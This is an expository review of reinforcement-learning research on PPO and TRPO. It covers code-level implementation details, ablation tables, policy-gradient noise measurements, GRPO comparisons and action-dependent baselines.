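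In a neural network, updates from other samples can also push the ratio for one action out of the range. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gradient is an average over the batch, so the weights keep changing even when some samples contribute nothing. Language-model trainers sometimes use the first-step result to simplify their code. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an implementation taking only one gradient step per sample can leave out the clipping logic.

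### Nine changes in the standard PPO code

Engstrom and colleagues read the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines and found nine changes that the PPO paper describes only briefly or not at all:

- **Value function clipping.** The paper trains the value network to minimize the squared error between its prediction and a target. The code also computes the error after clipping the new prediction to within ε of the previous one, and uses the larger error: $\max\left[(V - V_{\text{target}})^2,\, (\mathrm{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - V_{\text{target}})^2\right]$.
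- **Reward scaling.** The code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum.
- **Orthogonal initialization.** The code starts each layer's weights as an orthogonal matrix and multiplies them by a factor that varies by layer. The factor for the policy's output layer is 0.01, so the untrained policy behaves almost the same way in every state.
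- **Learning rate annealing.** On some tasks the code lowers the learning rate of Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes. On MuJoCo it falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to 0.
- **Reward clipping.** The code cuts off rewards outside a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
- **Observation normalization.** The code rescales each number in the state to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
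- **Observation clipping.** The code also cuts off observations outside a range, usually −10 to 10.
- **Tanh activations.** The networks use the hyperbolic tangent between layers, which squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1.
- **Global gradient clipping.** If the combined gradient of the policy and value networks has a length above 0.5, the code shrinks it to 0.5.

None of these changes depends on PPO's objective, and almost all of them are easy to add to TRPO. The TRPO code that researchers used for comparison did not have them, so comparing standard PPO with standard TRPO changed both the update rule and the surrounding code.

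### Switching four changes on and off

Engstrom and colleagues began by testing the first four changes in every on/off combination. They trained the resulting 16 versions of PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d. For each version, they tried a range of learning rates with five seeds each and kept the rate with the best average performance. This left 80 agents per task, 40 with any given change and 40 without it.

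Reward scaling, learning rate annealing and the initialization each clearly affected the scores, and PPO needed all three to reach its best result. Value function clipping showed no clear benefit. The team retuned the learning rate for each version, which strengthens the design because a change can look useless at a learning rate that suits the code without it. Testing all nine changes this way would have taken 512 versions, and the team did not have the computing power, so it did not test the separate effects of the other five.

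The changes also altered how far the policy moved. Engstrom and colleagues compared TRPO, PPO and PPO-M, their name for PPO with none of the nine changes, on Humanoid. In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio in the batch regularly exceeded 1.2, as the first-step argument predicts, though a single sample out of 2,048 is enough to cause this. The average KL stayed within TRPO's limit of 0.07 for all three algorithms, but in PPO-M it rose during training, while in PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. PPO and PPO-M have the same objective, so the code changes must be responsible for the difference. Annealing is a likely cause, because it lowers the learning rate towards zero and so makes later steps smaller.

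### The two-by-two comparison

The main experiment separated the effect of the update rule from that of the code changes. Engstrom and colleagues added the code changes to TRPO to make TRPO+. TRPO's policy has no Adam learning rate to lower during training, so they lowered its KL limit instead. They trained at least 80 agents for each algorithm on each of three tasks. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

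| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with code changes | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| PPO-M, without | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO+, with code changes | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| TRPO, without | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |

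The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO scores higher than TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. The other two rows can be used to split each gap into parts.

| Effect on the score | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the code changes to PPO | +557 | +371 | +132 |
| Adding the code changes to TRPO | +259 | +423 | +444 |
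| **Mean effect of the code changes** | **+408** | **+397** | **+288** |
| Replacing TRPO's step with PPO's, with code changes | +242 | +47 | −224 |
| Replacing TRPO's step with PPO's, without code changes | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| **Mean effect of PPO's step** | **+93** | **+73** | **−68** |

The two means add up to the original gap on each task. On Walker2d, 408 of the 501 points come from the code changes and 93 from PPO's step. On Humanoid, the code changes account for more than the whole gap, because PPO's step lowers the score on average.

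The means hide an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. On Walker2d, adding the code changes to TRPO raises the score by 259 points, and then switching to PPO's step raises it by another 242, so the step seems to account for almost half the improvement. Switching the step first lowers the score by 56 points, and the code changes then raise it by 557, so the code seems to account for all of the improvement. Neither order is more correct. On Humanoid the interaction is reversed, and the code changes helped TRPO much more than PPO.

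On Hopper, both differences between the steps are small enough to be chance. On Walker2d, the 56-point loss could be chance, but the 242-point gain probably is not. On Humanoid, both differences are far larger than the uncertainty. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that the choice of algorithm did not seem to have a significant effect once the code was held constant. This fits Hopper but not Humanoid, where TRPO+ beat PPO by 28%.

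The paper's summary figures are labelled as averages but are maxima, because both formulas take the larger of two absolute differences. The paper reports an "average algorithmic improvement" of 242, 99 and 224 points for the three tasks, and an "average code-level improvement" of 557, 421 and 444. (The scores in the table give 423 for Hopper, not 421.) The absolute values also hide which method scored higher. For example, the 224 points on Humanoid are a lead for TRPO+. True averages support the paper's conclusion more strongly, because the code effect is then more than four times as large as the step effect on every task, instead of two to four times.

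### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping by setting ε to 10³². This version, PPO-NoClip, kept code-level changes of the same kind.

| Task | PPO | PPO-NoClip | PPO-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 | 2,735 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 | 2,142 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 674 |

On all three tasks, PPO-NoClip (the code changes without clipping) had a higher mean than PPO-M (clipping without the code changes). Its mean was close to full PPO's on Hopper and Humanoid but 13% lower on Walker2d, where the confidence intervals do not overlap.

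In the original PPO paper, by contrast, removing the limit gave a very poor score of −0.39. Schulman and colleagues kept the other hyperparameters fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues retuned them and chose a learning rate for PPO-NoClip that was 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. Small steps keep the policy close to its predecessor even without a clip, so both results can be right. Clipping makes a larger learning rate safe, and a researcher who removes it without lowering the learning rate will overestimate its importance.

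### How far the result can be trusted

Engstrom and colleagues did not tune the four algorithms in the two-by-two table equally. For PPO, they kept the code changes as they were in OpenAI Baselines and searched over learning rates and the clipping range. For TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip, they also searched over the code changes and their settings. On Humanoid, the chosen TRPO+ differed from plain TRPO in its KL limit, its value network's learning rate, its gradient clipping and how it estimated advantages. The wider search may therefore account for some of the 444 points credited to the code and some of TRPO+'s lead over PPO. The published settings also list a gradient clip of −1 for PPO, which probably means the ninth change was switched off.

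The study tested PPO and TRPO on three MuJoCo tasks, a narrow basis for a claim about two general-purpose algorithms. Its first version also had a bug in the PPO and TRPO code, so a study of code details can itself be affected by them. Engstrom and colleagues credit Chloe Hsu with finding the bug, and the published numbers were produced after it was fixed.

Later summaries often overstate these results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably" from the full algorithm and that TRPO with the code changes (TRPO+) "matches" PPO. The first claim is wrong for Walker2d, and the second is wrong for Humanoid, where TRPO+ was clearly better than PPO.

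### An experiment in which TRPO won

Tomar and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in their own code while testing a new algorithm. They trained TRPO and PPO on six MuJoCo tasks for 10 million steps with five seeds. One set of runs had no code-level changes, and another had five (value clipping, reward and observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and annealing) plus generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which reduces the noise in advantage estimates by relying partly on the value network's predictions.

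| Task | TRPO, without | PPO, without | TRPO, with | PPO, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,382 | 1,281 | 1,979 | 2,051 |
| Walker2d | 2,454 | 424 | 4,473 | 1,490 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,726 | 617 | 3,751 | 2,041 |
| Ant | 1,716 | −40 | 4,682 | 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 | 448 | 4,414 | 529 |
| Humanoid Standup | 100,408 | 96,068 | 149,847 | 97,223 |

TRPO had the higher mean in every comparison except Hopper with the code changes, where PPO led by 72 points, and Humanoid without them, which was a tie. Tomar and colleagues concluded that TRPO is the better algorithm and described this as consistent with Engstrom and colleagues. The two studies agree only in part. Both contradict the claim that clipping made PPO better than TRPO, but PPO's step did better in four of the six comparisons in the two-by-two table. The studies also differ on the size of the step's effect. On Walker2d, Tomar and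 colleagues found that TRPO's step added about 2,500 points on average, while the code changes added about 1,500.

Part of the disagreement may come from when performance is measured. Tomar and colleagues observed that PPO improved up to about one million steps, the usual length of a MuJoCo experiment, and then got worse on some tasks. On Ant, both algorithms scored about 1,000 at one million steps, but then TRPO kept improving while PPO collapsed. PPO's settings came from the 2017 paper, which had tested one million steps, so they may have been unsuitable for a run ten times as long. Tomar and colleagues' PPO also scored 1,490 on Walker2d, against 3,292 for the PPO of Engstrom and colleagues, which suggests a difference in code or tuning that neither paper explains.

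The two papers also define a "minimal" algorithm differently. Engstrom and colleagues kept GAE, while Tomar and colleagues removed it along with the code changes. Tomar and colleagues single out GAE as an especially important source of PPO's performance, so their minimal PPO is weaker than PPO-M.

### Thirty-seven details

Engstrom and colleagues counted nine changes, but a faithful copy of PPO needs many more. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), an ICLR Blog Track post by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, lists 13 that apply to all tasks, 9 for Atari, 9 for robot control, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for agents that take several actions at once. Some are easy to miss, such as setting Adam's ε constant to 10⁻⁵, a value that appears neither in the PPO paper nor among the code's adjustable settings. On Atari, the code presses the fire button at the start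 of games that require it, and according to the post, nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind seemed to know where this step came from.

The official code itself changed over time, and the scores changed with it:

| Version of OpenAI's PPO code | Breakout | Pong | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 274.8 | 20.7 | about 1,750 |
| Rewritten, 2018 benchmark | 114.3 | 13.7 | 1,669 |
| Final, 2020 | 409.3 | 20.6 | 2,149 |

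PPO's score on Breakout fell by more than half and then more than tripled across versions of the code. A paper that compared its method with the 2018 version would have had a much lower score to beat than one that used the final version. Huang and colleagues wrote new code with the same details as the final version. In tests on three environments per category with three seeds each, their scores closely matched the original's.

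They turned the first-step argument into a test for bugs. In the first minibatch of each batch, every probability ratio must equal 1, since the policy has not yet changed. If any ratio differs, the code has failed to reproduce the probabilities it computed when collecting the data. They also recommend keeping each algorithm in a single file, so that a researcher who gets a higher score can compare two files and see every line that changed.

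The ICLR Blog Track post lists implementation details for matching the official code but does not test what each one contributes. The economics survey nevertheless cites the list as evidence that omitting any one detail produces materially different results. The post also cites ablations in which several details made little difference, and a large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues that found value function clipping harmful. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that many implementations leave out this clipping.

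Huang and colleagues still recommend PPO's clipped objective because it takes less computation than TRPO's, though they accept that the two perform about the same once the other details match. PPO became popular for a different reason, its higher scores.

### The step rule in shared code

A cleaner test of a step rule keeps the surrounding code the same. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) ran such a test on PPO's clipping and the KL penalties that the 2017 paper had offered as an alternative. A penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the objective, where β is either fixed or adjusted after each batch. All versions used the same networks, normalization and annealing, and trained for one million steps with five seeds. The ± figures are standard deviations.

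| Task | Clipping | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,955 ± 312 | 2,111 ± 1,066 | 2,207 ± 1,117 |
| Hopper | 2,598 ± 278 | 2,616 ± 208 | 2,236 ± 365 |
| Walker2d | 3,717 ± 425 | 3,995 ± 402 | 3,639 ± 374 |
| Ant | 2,193 ± 361 | 16 ± 16 | 159 ± 86 |
| Humanoid | 660 ± 70 | 342 ± 31 | 553 ± 22 |

The choice between clipping and a penalty hardly matters on the first three tasks. On Ant, clipping scored almost 14 times as much as the better penalty, although every version had the same code-level changes. Engstrom and colleagues did not test Ant, and a study limited to tasks like Hopper could easily miss such an effect. The size of the gap may depend on tuning, because Colletti and Holzinger chose β and the KL target using CartPole (a simple balancing task), HalfCheetah and Hopper, and those settings may not have suited the penalties on Ant and Humanoid.

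They also proved that clipping is equivalent to a KL penalty with β set separately for each sample. In their version of the penalty, the gradient from one sample is proportional to $\hat{A} + \beta/r$, which is zero when β equals $-r\hat{A}$. Clipping also zeroes the gradient of a sample that has moved too far in the rewarded direction, so setting β to $-r\hat{A}$ for those samples and to 0 for all others reproduces PPO's gradient. Their runs with this penalty matched clipping exactly on every task, as expected from the proof. An ordinary penalty applies a single β to the whole batch, so a β large enough to restrain a few extreme samples also holds back all the others.

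Colletti and Holzinger cite earlier work that reached different conclusions elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues (2020) found that a KL penalty matched or beat clipping outside the usual setting of MuJoCo tasks with normally distributed actions, and Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that PPO does not need ratio clipping. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) replaces clipping with a penalty on the probability ratio, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a quadratic penalty of this kind to language models, citing instabilities that clipping causes in large-scale training. Unlike the clip, a quadratic penalty still has a gradient after the ratio leaves the clipping range, so it can pull the policy back.

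## How noisy the policy gradient is, measured on PPO and TRPO

PPO and TRPO differ in how far they let an update move the policy, but both take the update's direction from a policy gradient estimated on about 2,000 steps of experience. In theory, these estimates scatter around the true gradient without bias, so their errors cancel out over many updates and the return rises. Ilyas and colleagues measured the scatter on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper.

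### Ten estimates of one gradient

Ilyas and colleagues took policies from several points in training and collected independent batches of experience with each, keeping its weights fixed. They computed ten gradient estimates per policy and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Cosine similarity ignores length, which suits deep RL because optimizers such as Adam largely discard the gradient's length.

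Their first test averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of gradient estimates. The second compared each estimate with a "true" gradient, computed from ten million state-action pairs on Humanoid and about one million on the other tasks. They repeated both tests with several agents per algorithm and with batches of increasing size.

At the usual 2,000 steps, agreement was poor in both tests, and some of the correlations were zero or negative. Agreement was slightly better on Walker2d and Hopper than on Humanoid, the hardest task. The estimates also got worse as training went on, although the agents were still improving and far from the maximum reward. The steps that PPO and TRPO took, which differ from the raw gradient, were just as inconsistent.

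Ilyas and colleagues point out that a batch of 2,000 steps contains far fewer than 2,000 independent samples, because steps from the same episode are correlated. An untrained Hopper falls over almost at once, so a batch holds many short episodes. A well-trained one can stay up for the full 1,000 steps, in which case a batch holds only about two episodes.

### What a cosine of 0.10 means

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that predicts the cosine from the amount of noise. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of a one-sample estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. At the fork in the maze, ν was about 7,200 without a baseline function, so it took about 7,200 visits to bring the error down to the size of the gradient.

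The average of B samples equals the true gradient plus an error, and the squared length of the error is ν/B times that of the gradient. In a network with thousands of weights, the error is nearly at right angles to the gradient. By Pythagoras, the estimate is then √(1 + ν/B) times as long as the gradient, and the cosine is the ratio of the two lengths. Two independent estimates have only the true gradient in common, so the same factor applies twice:

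$$\cos(\text{estimate},\,\text{truth}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}} \qquad \cos(\text{estimate},\,\text{estimate}) \approx \frac{1}{1+\nu/B}$$

The table uses ν = 200,000 per step, a value chosen for illustration.

| Steps per estimate | Cosine with the true gradient | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 67,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

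Two gradient estimates can look unrelated even though each contains a usable signal. The Humanoid policy in these experiments has about 29,400 weights, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.006 with any given vector. A cosine of 0.10 with the true gradient is 17 times this chance level. A cosine of 0.01 between two estimates is less than twice the chance level, so noise can easily bring the measured value to zero or below, especially if it is concentrated in a few directions.

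Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two control tasks, treating each episode as one sample. They estimated the noise scale from batches of 65,536 episodes and used it to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum, where the agent swings up and balances a pole.

Their full formula replaces the 1 in the numerator with c, the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient. If the estimates are biased, c is below 1, and more data cannot raise the cosine above c. The pairwise test of Ilyas and colleagues cannot detect such a bias, since ten estimates can all point in nearly the same wrong direction. Their second test may miss it too, if they computed the reference gradient with the same estimated advantages. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the reference from the actual returns of about two million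 episodes.

### Why the estimates get worse during training

In MuJoCo tasks the policy usually outputs an average action and adds random noise to it, with a standard deviation σ that also changes during training. As σ shrinks, the log-probability of an action becomes more sensitive to the weights. Halving σ doubles the size of each gradient sample and so quadruples the variance, but the true gradient does not grow to match.

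Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, worked out the effect exactly for simple systems. Their noise-to-signal ratio is the same as ν for REINFORCE without a baseline. In a linear system whose starting states vary much more than the actions, the ratio grows in proportion to 1/σ². The best policy in these systems has no random noise, so the ratio can grow without limit as training approaches that policy.

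In one of Han and Yang's simulations, a single bad gradient step near the optimum made the policy collapse. The collapse happened later with a larger batch and never happened with exact gradients, so sampling error was the cause. The simulated systems had only a handful of parameters. Han and Yang also trained neural networks on Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the noise ratio and the score fluctuated together, which is weaker evidence that one causes the other.

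According to Han and Yang, a baseline function can remove this blow-up only if its error shrinks along with σ.

### A value network that is wrong by half

The value networks that Ilyas and colleagues examined were trained on a target made from their own previous predictions plus the estimated advantages. They fitted this target well, even on unseen data, but their predictions were off by about 50% from the returns the policy actually earned.

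To see how much this mattered, the team fitted a better value function to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. Using it as the baseline function made the gradient estimates scatter much less. The agent's own value network reduced the scatter only slightly compared with no baseline function, at least at 2,000 steps. Even so, having a baseline function raised reward almost tenfold.

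Advantage normalization may explain the small difference. The objective that Ilyas and colleagues describe subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the comparison kept this step, the condition without a baseline function still had a constant baseline. Subtracting even a plain average can remove most of the noise. For an untrained policy on Pendulum with five-step episodes, Wei and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 70,000 without a baseline function and 10 after subtracting the average score of 16 attempts that began in the same state.

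### Updates that raise the objective and lower the reward

PPO and TRPO maximize a surrogate for the true return, built from probability ratios and estimated advantages. Ilyas and colleagues checked whether the surrogate and the true reward rise together. They moved the policy's weights along an update direction and along a random direction, and measured both quantities at each point, estimating the true reward from a million state-action pairs.

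Early in training, the surrogate objective and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later, when updates were computed from the usual 2,000 steps, moving in the direction that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far larger batches, TRPO's update direction matched the true reward much better, but PPO's still led to lower reward.

Noise is unlikely to explain the PPO result, because the gradient estimates at that batch size were close to the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues do not give a cause. One possibility is that PPO takes long steps, which often move the probability ratio outside the clipping range, where the surrogate is less reliable.

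### Why agents learn anyway

Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that the estimates are good enough to raise the reward consistently. The formula from Wei and colleagues may explain why: the expected gain from a small update of fixed length is proportional to the cosine between the update and the true gradient. One million steps of experience, the usual MuJoCo budget, allow 488 updates of 2,048 steps each. At a cosine of 0.10, these make about as much progress as 49 updates in exactly the right direction. A single update with a cosine of 0.95 would need two million steps of experience, twice the whole budget. The figure of 49 is probably optimistic, because it leaves out curvature and the damage that movement perpendicular to the true gradient can do.

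Hu, Pi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if, in every state, it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It is therefore enough to estimate the sign of each advantage correctly, even if the estimated size is wrong.

Advantages can also have the wrong sign when the value network is off by half. At the fork, a prediction of 0.425 instead of the correct 0.85 makes both advantages positive, so a visit to the right pushes the policy towards the worse action. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that a network can hardly satisfy the condition for every state and action at once. They tested their method on a pendulum and a simulated drone but did not measure how often the signs were right.

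Another reply is that small batches cause the trouble. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI claimed in a 2018 talk that many of the instabilities found by Henderson and colleagues disappear with more samples. Han and Yang's simulations support this for policy collapse. The PPO result above is evidence that more samples don't fix the problem completely, and Ilyas and colleagues add that better gradient estimates can require lower learning rates and lead to degenerate behaviour.

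### Less noise or more restraint

In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) argue that in at least one setting baseline functions work by restraining the updates, rather than by reducing variance, which is the usual explanation. They studied the natural policy gradient, which is related to TRPO's update and divides the reward of the sampled action by the probability of choosing that action.

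Suppose the agent at the fork uses this update with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. Every return is positive, so each visit makes the chosen direction more likely, even if it is the worse one. If the agent keeps going right, the probability of going right rises from 0.50 to 0.84, then to 0.94 and 0.97. After ten visits to the right, the chance of going left is about one in 13,000. About 38% of runs would go right on every visit and never learn that left is better.

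With the correct value of 0.85 as the baseline function, going right has an advantage of −0.01, so each visit makes it less likely. When there are many actions, a mediocre one can still have a positive advantage, but that advantage shrinks as the policy chooses it more often, because the policy's average return approaches that action's return. Mei and colleagues proved that the probability of the other actions then falls slowly enough for the agent to keep trying them all, and that the policy converges to the best one.

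The variance of the update is unbounded in both cases because the update still divides by a small probability. So variance reduction can't explain the difference between success and failure here. The earlier study *Beyond Variance Reduction* reported that the noise and curvature in standard optimization theory do not determine how such agents learn.

The proof assumes exact state values and a policy with a separate weight for each action in each state, and a MuJoCo agent has neither. Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with 88% probability on the second-best action and needed about eight million updates to move away from it. The result shows that restraining the updates can be the main benefit of a baseline function, but not that it is in PPO. It is consistent with the finding that a value network raised the reward almost tenfold while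 barely reducing the scatter of the gradient estimates.

### Gains that come from controlling noise

Noise in the policy gradient makes it hard to tell where a performance gain comes from, because many ordinary settings, most directly batch size, change how much of that noise reaches the policy. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which trains language models without a value network and scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. PPO can use its value network as a baseline and as a substitute for part of the future reward. This substitution reduces noise but adds bias when the network is wrong.

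They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics problems, using three seeds per setting and the same update rule for both methods. The scores are average accuracy in percent on five test sets.

| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance on value network | PPO, lighter reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
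| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 |

A paper that used 16 answers per update could credit the value network with a gain of 1.4 points over GRPO, while a comparison of the same two methods with 1,024 answers would show a gain of 2.0 points from removing it, even if both experiments were run correctly. Every run took the same number of updates, so the large batches also used far more data.

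The formula for the cosine shows how the order can flip. Suppose PPO has a noise scale of 1,000 and c = 0.8, and GRPO has a noise scale of 4,000 and c = 1. With 100 samples, PPO's cosine is 0.24 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 65,536 samples, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.97. The two are equal at about 4,300 samples. Wei and colleagues measured c and ν only on the control tasks, so for language models this is only a likely explanation.

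Normalizing the advantages also changes the noise. Subtracting the batch average acts as a constant baseline, so a researcher who removes the value network but keeps this step still has some variance reduction. Dividing by the standard deviation can hurt performance. On Pendulum with 25-step episodes, Wei and colleagues found that the standard deviation within groups of attempts was eventually 657 times larger at the 95th percentile than at the 5th. Dividing by it gave starting states where all attempts scored nearly the same as much weight as those where the choice of action mattered, and GRPO did worse.

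Smaller steps spread the errors in the gradient estimates over more updates. Learning rate annealing, one of the code changes PPO needed in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, makes the steps smallest when those estimates are worst. Part of its benefit may therefore come from limiting the effect of noise, though the study did not test this.

### Measuring noise during training

A researcher can estimate the noise scale without ten million samples. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes a method that splits each batch into smaller ones, measures how much their gradients differ, and sets the next batch size from the result. The method estimates the squared length of the true gradient by subtracting the estimated noise from the squared length of the batch gradient.

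That subtraction is sensitive to small errors when the cosine is low. When ν/B is 100, the batch gradient's squared length is about 101 units, of which 100 are noise and 1 is signal, so a 2% error in the noise estimate is twice as large as the signal. The method should therefore work best with batches that are already fairly large.

Evidence for a link between cleaner gradients and better learning is mixed. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), which studies language-model agents that act over many turns, cites 2008 work by Roberts and Tedrake in which the signal-to-noise ratio tracked learning performance. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) repeated the cosine test on Hopper with 30 estimates, found better agreement when PPO had a more accurate value network, and linked this to those agents' higher scores.

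By contrast, *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) compared PPO's gradients with a reference gradient estimated from ten million samples at 20 points in training, and found that agents with more accurate gradients did not reliably learn better. The study suggests that the gradient affects learning and learning also changes the gradient. Han and Yang's result gives a reason to expect this, because a better policy is often closer to the optimum, where the estimates are noisier. Comparing two agents' gradients at the same point in training therefore confounds the quality of each method with its agent's progress. Wei and colleagues avoided this by applying both methods to the same frozen policy.

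### GRPO on classical control tasks

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested whether PPO needs its value network on five classical tasks, including HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They replaced it with simpler baseline functions, such as the batch average, a moving average or a random number, and with GRPO's comparison within a group. Each agent trained for one million steps, with ten seeds per setting.

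PPO with its value network clearly beat every alternative on four of the five tasks, and the alternatives performed about as well as each other. The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. Larger groups did worse than groups of eight, although they should give a steadier average.

PPO differed from the other methods in more than its baseline function. Standard PPO updated the policy after 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, while the others waited for complete episodes. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, that allows about 976 rounds of updates for PPO and 125 for the rest. PPO also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the others did not discount them. None of the alternatives learned HalfCheetah without discounting, but GRPO made progress with a factor of 0.9. The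 groups also combined episodes from different starting states, whereas GRPO normally compares attempts at the same task.

The results still fit the measurements of Wei and colleagues, who used matched starting states and found a noise scale of about 4,000 episodes for GRPO on HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes. At that noise scale, a gradient estimated from eight episodes, the batch size de Oliveira and colleagues used, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with the true gradient. In Wei and colleagues' tests, PPO that relied less on its value network still led on that task at 65,536 episodes per update.

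## Action-dependent baseline functions: a noise reduction the methods did not deliver

A better baseline function can make the gradient estimate less noisy, which should let PPO and TRPO learn from less experience. The standard baseline function depends only on the state. Four papers presented at the ICLR conference in 2017 and 2018 made it depend on the action as well, and reported less noise, no added bias and faster learning. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, re-ran the published code of three of the four papers and traced the gains to other causes.

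### The estimator and its correction term

At the fork in the maze, an action-dependent function could subtract the exact return of each turn, 0.86 after a left and 0.84 after a right. Every sample would then be zero, so the estimate would have no noise, but the policy would learn nothing. The new methods therefore add back what the subtraction removes on average:

$$\hat g = \big(\hat A(s,a,\tau) - \phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

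Here $\tau$ is everything that happens after the action, $\hat A$ is the advantage estimated from it, and $\phi$ is the baseline function. The last term is the correction term, which at the fork equals the true gradient, 0.005. The two uses of $\phi$ cancel on average, so a badly chosen $\phi$ can add noise but not bias.

The correction term involves only $\phi$ and the policy, so a program can compute it without running the environment. The four papers handle it in different ways:

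- **Q-Prop**, by Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Prop*, trains a critic, a network that predicts the return from a state and an action, on stored experience from earlier policies. It replaces the critic with a straight-line approximation around the policy's average action, for which the correction term has an exact formula.
- **Stein control variates**, by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Action-dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity*, allow curved functions too. (A control variate is a quantity with a known average that statisticians subtract to reduce noise.) The method writes each action as the policy's average action plus scaled random noise, and differentiates $\phi$ through that formula.
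- **LAX**, by Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, uses the same kind of estimator but trains $\phi$ to minimize the variance of the gradient directly.
- **Per-dimension functions**, by Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, need no correction term. A robot policy usually draws each joint's action independently, so the function for one joint can depend on the actions of all the others without adding bias.

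Each paper reported an improvement over a method whose baseline function depended only on the state:

| Method | Task and measure | State only | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Prop | Humanoid, episodes to reach a return of 2,500 | more than 30,000 | 14,750 |
| Stein control variates | Humanoid, reward after 10 million steps | 2,207 | 3,847 |
| LAX | Inverted Pendulum, episodes to solve | 6,243 | 2,067 |
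| Per-dimension functions | Matching a target with 2,000 numbers, iterations to solve | 671.5 | 595.5 |

The gains varied by task. Q-Prop reached an average return of 4,000 on HalfCheetah with about a tenth of TRPO's experience, but on Hopper TRPO reached the threshold slightly sooner. The Stein results are averages over three seeds and use the best of three learning rates and five training lengths for the extra network, while the comparison method had no such network to tune.

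### Three sources of noise

To find the most noise an action-dependent baseline could remove, Tucker and colleagues used the law of total variance, which splits a quantity's variance into the average variance within groups and the variance between the group averages.

Grouping the gradient samples by state separates the noise within each state from the differences between states. Grouping the samples within a state by action then separates the noise that follows an action from the differences between actions. The result has three parts:

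$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \Sigma_\tau + \Sigma_a + \Sigma_s$$

$$\Sigma_\tau = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{\tau \mid s,a}\big(\hat A(s,a,\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$$\Sigma_a = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a \mid s}\big((\hat A(s,a) - \phi(s,a))\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

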